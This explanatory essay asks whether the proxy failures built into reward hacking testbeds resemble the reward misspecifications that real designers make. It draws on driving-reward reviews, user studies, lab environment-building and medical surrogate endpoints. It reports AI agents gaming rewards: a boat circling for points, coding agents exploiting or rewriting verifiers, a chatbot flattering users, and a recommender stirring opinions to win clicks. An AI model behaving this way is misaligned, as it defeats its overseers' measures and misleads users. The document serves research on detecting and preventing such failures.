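# How realistic are the proxy failures built into reward hacking testbeds?

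## Proxies, true rewards and the environments built to study them

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score on the measure its designers gave it but a poor result on what they wanted. It is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A piece of software, the agent, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number, its reward. The reward function sets this number for each state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. During training, an algorithm has the agent act many times and adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to more reward become more frequent. Training aims to raise the sum of rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. The expected sum is the value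 of the policy.

The designer's intentions enter this procedure only through the reward function and the choice of environment, so it helps to distinguish the true reward from the proxy. The true reward is the quantity the designer wants increased, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the measurable reward used in its place for training or scoring. Any difference between the two is a misspecification. Many misspecifications are harmless, and the harmful case is reward hacking, in which behaviour scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

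### The CoastRunners boat

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI were training agents on video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

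The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the course. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

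The score was a reasonable choice, because a person trying to finish the race hits the targets on the way, so points and progress tend to rise together for human players. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the points as a badly designed shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping is safe when it is "potential-based", meaning that the agent's reward is the change in some fixed function of the state, so a loop back to the starting point adds up to zero. Here the targets reappear, so the agent gains points on every loop. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. If they are right, the fault lay in the combination of the scoring rule, the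 water, the targets and their timing, and nobody could have found it by reading the rule alone.

### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the value of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its value under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

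J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected value of one reward while lowering that of the other. If no pair of policies in the set allows this, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms: the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Suppose each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no selection of rooms scores higher than another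 on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

That second result no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability one half, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy is worth 0.5 on both rewards, while the second is worth 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The two rewards now rank the policies in opposite orders, so the proxy that looked safe is hackable.

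Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. When action probabilities can vary continuously, the possible policies fill a region in the space of these frequencies, and each reward function has a gradient there, the direction in which value rises fastest. If two rewards rank the policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same value, some small change of policy raises value under one and lowers it under the other. So over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the theorem from a more general argument about such gradients.

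The theorem also holds when we consider only policies that come within any fixed margin of the best achievable proxy score, which are arguably the only ones that matter because training will discard the rest. Exceptions are possible when the list of policies is finite, as the robot with its eight possible selections shows. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite list, every reward has some non-trivial unhackable partner, a result to which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor missing condition. But this shows only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer may well have picked another.

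Almost any imperfect proxy is therefore hackable, so the definition cannot separate realistic proxies from absurd ones. The clearest absurd case is the true reward with its sign reversed. A racing boat trained to finish as late as possible will race badly, and the pair of rewards is hackable because every strict preference between policies flips. The CoastRunners score is also hackable, although competent people chose it in good faith and nobody would choose the reversed reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, discuss the reversed reward and note that optimising it lowers the true reward, but they would hesitate to call the result reward hacking because the function was never a reasonable proxy. They find the 2022 definition too restrictive, and their own instead requires that proxy and true reward correlate over ordinary behaviour. The 2022 definition also counts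 a constant reward as unhackable with respect to every other reward, even though an agent can learn nothing from it.

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when optimising a proxy is guaranteed to be safe, and a strict definition suits that purpose. They call theirs "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward also makes a pair hackable, though training on the proxy is unlikely to produce it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also warn that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that knowing a pair is hackable does not establish whether the trained policy is beneficial or detrimental. To determine that, they compare its results with what would have happened had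 nobody deployed an agent. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents hack a given proxy and how much damage they do.

### What testbeds are for

A testbed is an environment that researchers build or adapt to make reward hacking possible and measurable. Existing testbeds fall into three families.

- **Simulated control tasks** put an agent in charge of something like traffic or insulin doses, train it on a hand-written proxy and grade it on a hand-written true reward, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did with nine proxies in four environments.
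- **Learned reward models** are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and in this family a language model is optimised against such a prediction until the answers get worse.
- **Agent tasks with verifiers** give a language-model agent a job such as writing and running code, and a program, the verifier, decides whether the agent completed it.

The simplest use of a testbed is to measure how often agents hack rewards. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into synthetic machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1 percent of runs across seven frontier agents. A prompt that drew attention to the validity of results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Other testbeds are used to compare models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models to see whether additional reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking,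 and then measures how much a hardened environment reduces it.

Researchers also build test cases for detectors. Pan and colleagues proposed a task in which a detector receives one trusted policy and must flag other policies whose true reward has started to fall, with few false alarms. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) contains 3,632 records of agents exploiting verifiers, in versions edited for detection experiments.

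Researchers must know the true reward to do any of this. A boat that races well and a boat that circles a lagoon can score equally well on the proxy, so researchers need a second measure to tell them apart. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each of their small grid-based environments such a measure, a "performance function" that the agent never sees. They point out that in real applications this function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and that the designer has no access to it either. A designer who could write it down and compute it easily would often not need a proxy.

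Testbed designers get around this in different ways. In a simulation, they can declare what the true reward is. For language models, the natural judge is a person, but human judgements are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models trained on the labels served as the proxies.

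The true reward in a testbed is true only because the researchers define it that way. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a remedy in five environments. In four of them, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward, as an upper bound that they describe as impossible in practice. In the fifth, a large reward model served as the true reward, and they left this comparison out because they found that a policy could hack the large model too with enough optimisation.

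For agent tasks, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead embeds a way to cheat whose use can be detected automatically, so researchers don't have to judge each run afterwards. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method from text games to 89 coding tasks. In such a testbed, researchers know for certain whether the agent used the embedded cheat, which is less information than a full true reward would give but enough to count how often it happens.

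The drawback of this knowledge is that the designers of a testbed can know its loophole in advance. OpenAI's researchers discovered their mistake about CoastRunners only from the agent's behavior. A year later, Leike and colleagues rebuilt the game as a testbed with much the same loophole, which they knew about before any agent found it. A boat on a small square track earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the hidden performance function counts net clockwise progress around the track. The boat can earn as much by stepping back and forth over a single arrow as by sailing laps, without making any net progress. Researchers still use this environment. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trains its starting policies on the true return, because an agent trained on the proxy finds the exploit unaided.

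The boat race copies an error that somebody once made, but other testbed authors choose a flaw for convenience and say so. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lets a coding model rewrite the tests that grade it. The paper explains that the purpose is to make reward hacking observable, and it does not suggest that production systems are usually set up that way. Some loopholes in testbeds are accidental. *Terminal Wrench* found that agents could bypass more than 15 percent of the verifiers in one benchmark, whose designers had presumably meant them to work.

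Whether the wrong rewards in testbeds resemble the ones practitioners choose depends partly on how real proxies come to be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the false assumptions behind a bad specification are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer". In CoastRunners, the overlooked detail was that steering in a circle could raise the score without moving the boat along the course. If most real proxies fail because the designer overlooked a way the system's actions could affect the measure or the goal, then researchers who make a proxy by deleting a term from a known true reward, or by shrinking its weight, may be studying a different kind of error. That most real proxies fail this way is a hypothesis, and testing it means first looking at how designers arrive at their proxies.

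## How designers choose proxies

Few researchers have studied how people write reward functions. The main direct evidence comes from one review of published papers, one survey and two small user studies. People who build training tasks for language models have recently begun to describe how they do it.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Driving has no natural score, so anyone who trains a driving policy has to invent one. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that did so. They took all 13 papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, and added six from respected venues that focus more on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study and wrote to their authors, because only one of the ten fully described its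 reward function and training task.

They then applied eight sanity checks. A reward function has a fault if it

- includes shaping with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same,
- ranks two drives in the opposite order to a clear human consensus,
- implies a higher tolerance for risk than people have, or
- contains a loophole that trained agents learn to use.

The other four checks only give warnings: the reward omits an outcome that matters, counts one outcome twice, came from trial and error, or has an incomplete published description.

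Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. They rewarded cars for overtaking, for example, or penalised them for changing lanes or leaving the middle of the lane. Such terms describe how a good driver usually behaves, but exceptions are easy to think of. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

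Knox and colleagues checked preference orderings by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate the total reward in both cases for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total. The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, adds 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, they estimate that a parked car earns 0 points, a drive that crashes halfway earns 501 and a completed drive earns 1,003.

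Six of the seven driving rewards that Knox and colleagues list penalise collisions, either directly or through a penalty for ending the run early. The seventh was for a racing video game. The six are cases of misweighting, in which a proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance.

The remaining two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so the next check asked how much risk they allow. One was for crossing an intersection. A successful crossing earns 0.8, waiting until time runs out earns −1 and a crash earns −10.1. If p is the probability of success, attempting the crossing is worth the same as waiting when

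0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.83. An agent that makes slightly more than five successful crossings per crash therefore earns more than one that never moves. The other reward was stricter, but it would still favour driving over staying parked for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, on a rough estimate of that group's crash rate. None of the nine rewards demanded driving as safe as the drunk teenager's.

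These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gap is so large that better assumptions would probably not close it. A more serious objection is that low collision penalties may be deliberate. A heavy penalty can teach an agent that drives badly early in training never to move, so researchers have a reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

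The paper gives no count of missing attributes, but it does give an example, a reward for progress that ignores passengers' comfort and so could produce violent acceleration. The listed formulas show that none of the ten rewards has a term for fuel or vehicle wear, although the paper lists both among the things that matter in driving. The designers would have known that cars use fuel, so these omissions don't show that they overlooked anything.

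Eight author teams explained how they designed their rewards, and all described the same procedure. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched what it did, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the driving. This is good evidence about one research community, but all 19 publications are about driving and predate the current generation of AI systems.

### Experts writing rewards for a small grid

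*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how this procedure affects a reward function. The environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again. The true measure is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

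In the first experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score that the agents accumulated during training. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations between four algorithms' rankings of 107 expert-written rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A designer who tunes a reward until one algorithm performs well may therefore have a reward that suits only that algorithm. Some of the differences may reflect slow learning rather than a wrong goal, because the scores cover all of training.

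For the second experiment, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a cash bonus for the ten best agents. The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its true score with the best achievable. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, and the other 16 (53 percent) failed to encode the task.

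Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. 97 percent of all participants added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the true measure alone.

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, which gives some insight into where the errors came from. Most (83 percent) scored each state by how good it seemed. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Each number looks sensible alone, but an agent maximises the sum over the whole run, and the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Only 30 percent of the experts mentioned how rewards accumulate.

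Choosing between finished reward functions is also hard. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 recorded runs in the same environment and asked which of two reward functions better matched the ranking. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the true measure. When participants had only the reward functions to judge by, they succeeded 65 percent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

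Their success rate rose to 93 percent when they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and to 95 percent when they saw a plot as well. The coefficient compares a person's ranking of a set of runs with the ranking by total reward. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Muslimani and colleagues deliberately included rewards that grade states by their immediate appeal, so 65 percent is not an estimate of how often practitioners choose well in their own work. Both user studies also used the same toy problem, so they provide less independent evidence than two studies of different tasks would.

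### Proxies that track the goal in ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues argue instead that designers usually imagine a distribution of behaviour and write a reward that captures the goal under that distribution. A designer who wants to improve traffic flow might reward average vehicle speed because higher speeds correlate with shorter journeys when people drive in the usual way.

Their definition of a correlated proxy makes this precise. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, and let π₀ be a base policy, meaning the ordinary behaviour the designer has in mind, such as human driving. Then R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if r > 0 and

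E[ (R̃(s,a) − J(π₀,R̃)) / σ̃ × (R(s,a) − J(π₀,R)) / σ ] = r.

Here s is a state, a is an action, and E is an average that weights each state-action pair by how often the base policy produces it, with less weight on later steps. J(π₀,R̃) and J(π₀,R) are the mean proxy and true rewards under the same weighting, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. So r is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two rewards over the pairs that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

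The definition excludes the reversed reward, whose correlation with the true reward is −1. It doesn't limit how far the proxy and true reward may diverge in situations that the base policy never reaches. For example, an agent may learn to block a motorway's on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do on purpose. Traffic on the motorway then keeps moving fast while cars queue behind the agent.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for this account but don't test it on actual designers. They measured positive correlations in their five environments, which shows that those proxies fit the definition but not why anyone chose them. Knox and colleagues offer some indirect support in their driving review, where they remark that many shaping terms measure things that correlate strongly with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. The account also helps explain how a tiny collision penalty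 could go unnoticed, since the size of the penalty doesn't affect the correlation during ordinary driving without a crash.

The evidence of trial and error fits this account less well. A designer who adjusts the weights after every training run is responding to what half-trained agents do, and their behaviour may look nothing like human driving. The account also leaves out what the designer knows. A designer who rewards average speed, a correlated proxy, may have overlooked blocked on-ramps, or may have seen the danger and used the measure anyway because nothing better was available.

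### How language-model developers get their rewards

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers from an existing model, instead of writing a reward themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a reward model that predicts well on such answers is a correlated proxy, with the existing model as the base policy. The ordinary behaviour here is a real sample of text, so their account holds without assuming anything about what designers imagine.

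Users' ratings are another source of proxies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT using an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later explained that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a correlation over ordinary conversations. The updated model flattered its users, and OpenAI withdrew it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. If so, the relative weight of the two signals was part of the problem. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed in combination.

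For coding tasks, developers can use existing tests as verifiers instead of writing new ones. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the developers of SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, automated this. They started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and kept those that a project had accepted and that included new or modified tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and no passing test broke. This left 21,336 tasks.

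Kourabi and Patel expect that the leading labs do something similar, and they report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge* describes a project at Alibaba that built almost a million environments with verifiers. Programmers wrote the original tests to check a person's change to the code, and anyone who uses those tests as a reward also inherits their gaps.

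Labs also buy tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a grader. The grader may be a set of tests or a language model that scores the work against written criteria. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at labs and at companies that sell training environments. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. Experts hired through contracting firms often design the tasks, and Kourabi and Patel report that these contractors also specify the reward signals. The person who writes the proxy may therefore never see the training run that uses it, and Barber and Denain found that sellers don't always know how labs use their products.

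Buyers want rewards that are hard to hack, which interviewees consistently named as the most important mark of quality. They also want tasks of the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of attempts. A lab that selects tasks this way chooses its rewards partly for how easily a model can learn from them. Designers of driving rewards add shaping for the same reason.

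Some builders describe the compromises openly. Yue, who writes about building environments for agents that browse the web, notes that copies of websites make checking easy but remove what makes the live web difficult. Mechanize, a company that sells programming environments to labs, combines tests with grading by a language model. Its staff find that tests are reliable but require overly prescriptive instructions, while a language model is flexible but does not always give the same grade. They say the first versions of graders are rarely good enough and may be "incomplete in what they check, or simply wrong", so the staff revise them many times.

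This is also trial and error, but of a kind Knox and colleagues consider sound. They object to changing the reward to make learning easier, but accept changing it when the designer sees from an agent's behaviour that the reward measures the wrong thing. The builders' accounts deserve some caution, since careful grading is part of what these companies sell.

### Four reasons for a bad proxy

These accounts contain four different explanations of why a proxy might be bad, and the evidence for them is uneven.

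**The goal cannot be measured.** Knox and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to write a few reward terms for driving themselves. The fraction of the route completed is an obvious measure of progress, but it gives the same score to a car that always stops halfway and a car that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest. They would much rather use the second car. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a similar problem with code, where many solutions pass the tests but some are better designed. Difficulty with measurement cannot explain the mistakes in Hungry Thirsty, where the participants knew the true measure and could have used it as the reward.

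**The measure was convenient.** Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners about the reward function they had designed most recently, allowing several answers to each question. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written, while only ten had started by specifying a performance objective for the task. Designers also reuse existing software tests, so convenience evidently influences which proxies people choose, though neither finding shows how often the convenient choice was a bad one.

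**The designer tuned the reward until the behaviour looked right.** This is the best-documented practice of the four. Twenty-two of the 24 survey respondents had refined their reward by trial and error, as had all eight driving teams. Most respondents judged a reward by watching a trained agent. The Hungry Thirsty experiments show that a reward tuned this way can become too closely suited to a particular algorithm. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, and so would miss faults that take longer to emerge.

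**The designer overlooked a route.** There is less direct evidence for this explanation, partly because designers can find and close loopholes before they publish a reward. In the driving papers, Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, and suggest that the designers would have noticed any during trial runs and adjusted the reward. Seven of the 24 survey respondents had seen an agent exploit a loophole and changed the reward to close it. The language-model builders supply clearer examples. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model asked to fix a bug may find the answer in later versions of the code if the task's author carelessly left them accessible.

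The evidence therefore supports the view that tuning and misweighting are both common, at least in driving research. It cannot show what share of bad proxies come from overlooked routes. The samples are small and come from a few fields. Half of the survey respondents had most recently worked on robotics, and all 41 participants in the two user studies worked on the same toy problem. Neither the review nor the survey reports whether designers had foreseen the behaviour their rewards would encourage.

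Even a full record of a designer's thinking may not settle whether the designer overlooked a causal route. The participant whose agent would have drunk water forever had read all the rules of the grid, including that drinking removes thirst and that thirst returns, but missed how those rules and the four chosen numbers would add up over 200 steps. Whether this counts depends on how one defines "overlooking a causal route."

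## What a missed causal pathway is

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that changing one variable can directly change the next. Deciding whether a designer missed a causal pathway requires two of these graphs, one showing how the designer believes the task works and one showing how it really works.

The story behind the "cobra effect" makes a simple example. As Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, tell it, British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill for the money, which led to more cobras than before. Let A be what people do about the bounty, K the wild cobras they kill, B the cobras they breed, P the dead cobras they hand in and G the goal of having few living cobras. The authorities' graph is

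A → K → P and K → G.

The real graph has these arrows and also

A → B → P and B → G.

A pathway is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The designer has missed a pathway if it runs from the system's actions to the proxy or the goal in the real graph but is absent from the designer's graph. The authorities missed A → B → P, which let people earn the bounty without catching a wild snake, and A → B → G, which made the original problem worse.

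The notion has three forms:

- **An unseen way to raise the proxy**, such as breeding snakes for the bounty.
- **An unseen effect on the goal**, such as a drug's unknown side effect.
- **An unseen common cause**, which made proxy and goal rise and fall together although neither affects the other.

Gao and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a common cause. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. This case needs a slightly broader definition, because the designer may already know that the system can lengthen its answers. The designer has left out the arrows from informativeness to length and to quality, and has instead drawn an arrow from length to quality, even though length does not cause quality.

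### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has the most developed theory of such failures. It can take years to establish whether a treatment prolongs life, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, a laboratory result or physical sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The treatment corresponds to the action and the surrogate to the proxy. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail.

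**The surrogate is not in the causal pathway of the disease.** Pregnant women with HIV are much less likely to infect their babies if they have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But raising the count with a drug late in pregnancy does not reduce transmission, as Fleming explained in a later talk (*Presentation by Thomas Fleming*, published by the National Academies).

If a treatment affects only the pathway that runs through the surrogate, and the disease also harms patients in other ways, the surrogate will make the treatment look more beneficial than it is.

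**The treatment works through a pathway that bypasses the surrogate.** In children with chronic granulomatous disease, immune cells engulf bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers originally planned to judge the drug interferon-gamma by a surrogate, its effect on bacterial killing. They lengthened the trial before it began, and the drug cut serious infections by 70 percent with no detectable effect on bacterial killing.

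**The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease process.** A meta-analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments found that the treatments reduced cholesterol by 10 percent on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and overall mortality rose by 1 percent.

Fleming and DeMets think unintended effects of this last kind are usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate fails. These effects are also the most dangerous, because they can make a treatment worse than no treatment even when its surrogate result is good.

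Fleming and DeMets don't list unseen ways to raise the proxy as a separate category, but one of their examples comes close. A trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer used biopsy results as its surrogate. They worried that the drug would shrink the prostate and change its texture, which could alter the rate of false positives without affecting the cancer. Such routes should matter more in reinforcement learning than in medicine, because a training algorithm reinforces any behaviour that raises the proxy, while a drug's effects don't adapt to the proxy.

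The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) uncovered the best-known failure of a surrogate. Ventricular arrhythmias, irregular beats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of cardiac death. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed these arrhythmias effectively. US regulators approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although nobody had tested whether the drugs reduced deaths. Eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them.

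CAST randomly assigned heart-attack survivors to a drug or a placebo, and included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early, after 33 sudden deaths among patients on those drugs and 9 in the matching placebo group. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* reports that after a mean of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

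Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia itself, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators did not know the mechanism, but they could conclude that the drugs were killing people because random assignment had made the two groups alike in other respects. An experiment can show that a causal pathway exists before anyone knows its steps.

### Why correlation is not enough

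Fleming and DeMets point out that a measure can correlate with an outcome without being a valid surrogate for it. They cite two criteria from the statistician Ross Prentice that together are enough to make a surrogate valid: it must correlate with the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's entire net effect on the outcome. Correlation is usually easy to check, but the second criterion is not.

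Even perfect correlation does not guarantee that the second criterion is met. Suppose an untreated patient's risk equals the surrogate measurement, while a treated patient's risk is twice the measurement. The surrogate then predicts risk exactly within each group. But if treatment lowers the average measurement from 10 to 6, it raises the average risk from 10 to 12.

Something similar happened in a trial of patients with end-stage kidney disease, which Fleming described in the same National Academies talk. The surrogate was hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. Among patients on either a standard or a high dose of the drug Epogen, each 10-point rise in hematocrit went with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so it should have led to at least 25 percent fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate was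 30 percent higher in the high-dose group, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

Evidence that the surrogate causally affects the outcome is not enough either. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes a "surrogate paradox" in which a treatment raises the surrogate on average, the surrogate improves the outcome on average, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse on average. For example, suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 3 units in half of all patients, and each unit worsens their health by 1 point. In the other half, each unit would improve health by 3 points, but the treatment doesn't change the surrogate. On average, the treatment raises the surrogate by 1.5 units and one unit improves health by 1 point, yet the treatment lowers health by 1.5 points.

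The graph in this example is treatment → surrogate → health, and no arrow is missing. The failure occurs because the treatment moves the surrogate in the wrong people. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports three questions that Tyler VanderWeele, who works on causal inference, proposed for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. One is about this mismatch between people. The others are whether the treatment might harm patients without acting through the surrogate, and whether something else might explain the correlation between surrogate and outcome. The mismatch is a different kind of failure from these two, which correspond to an unseen effect on the goal and an unseen common cause.

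Statisticians have found conditions that exclude the paradox. The set in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) requires that

- higher surrogate values go with better outcomes within each group,
- treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards or leaves it unchanged, and
- treated patients do better than untreated patients with the same surrogate value.

Checking the last condition requires data on the outcome itself, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers therefore often rely on earlier trials, but a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another. Effects on blood lipids had predicted the benefits of statins. Torcetrapib, which works by a different mechanism, also improved patients' lipid levels, but a trial that added it to treatment ended early because more patients taking it died.

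A newly trained policy is like a new drug in that it may raise a correlated proxy through a different mechanism than the base policy did.

### Causal Goodhart and causal influence diagrams

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can destroy the relationship between a metric and a goal. In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to unusual situations where the old relationship no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, whoever uses the metric breaks the relationship by intervening in the system. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals breaks it.

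Manheim and Garrabrant note that causal Goodhart doesn't require any misunderstanding, so it can occur without a missed causal pathway. Windmills slow the wind, so building many in one place can invalidate the wind measurements that made the place attractive, even if the builder knows this. A teacher who alters students' recorded grades also knows that the students haven't learned anything more.

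Conversely, if a designer with the wrong graph only selects among existing cases and changes nothing, the mistake shows up as regressional or extremal Goodhart, not causal Goodhart. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* also makes this point. The closest match in the classification is the cobra effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant place under adversarial Goodhart. In the cobra effect, an agent changes some cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or that had always been constant. A cause that never varies shows no correlation with the metric in data from ordinary behaviour, so even a careful designer could not find it by studying correlations.

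Causal influence diagrams provide a way to search for such routes before training. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define them as causal graphs with special nodes for the agent's decision and for the utility it maximises. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to higher utility. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path

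decision → variable → utility.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions, perhaps by stirring strong emotions. A designer whose diagram showed only a direct path from posts to clicks would have missed this incentive. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The user's changed opinions are then no longer on any path to the reward.

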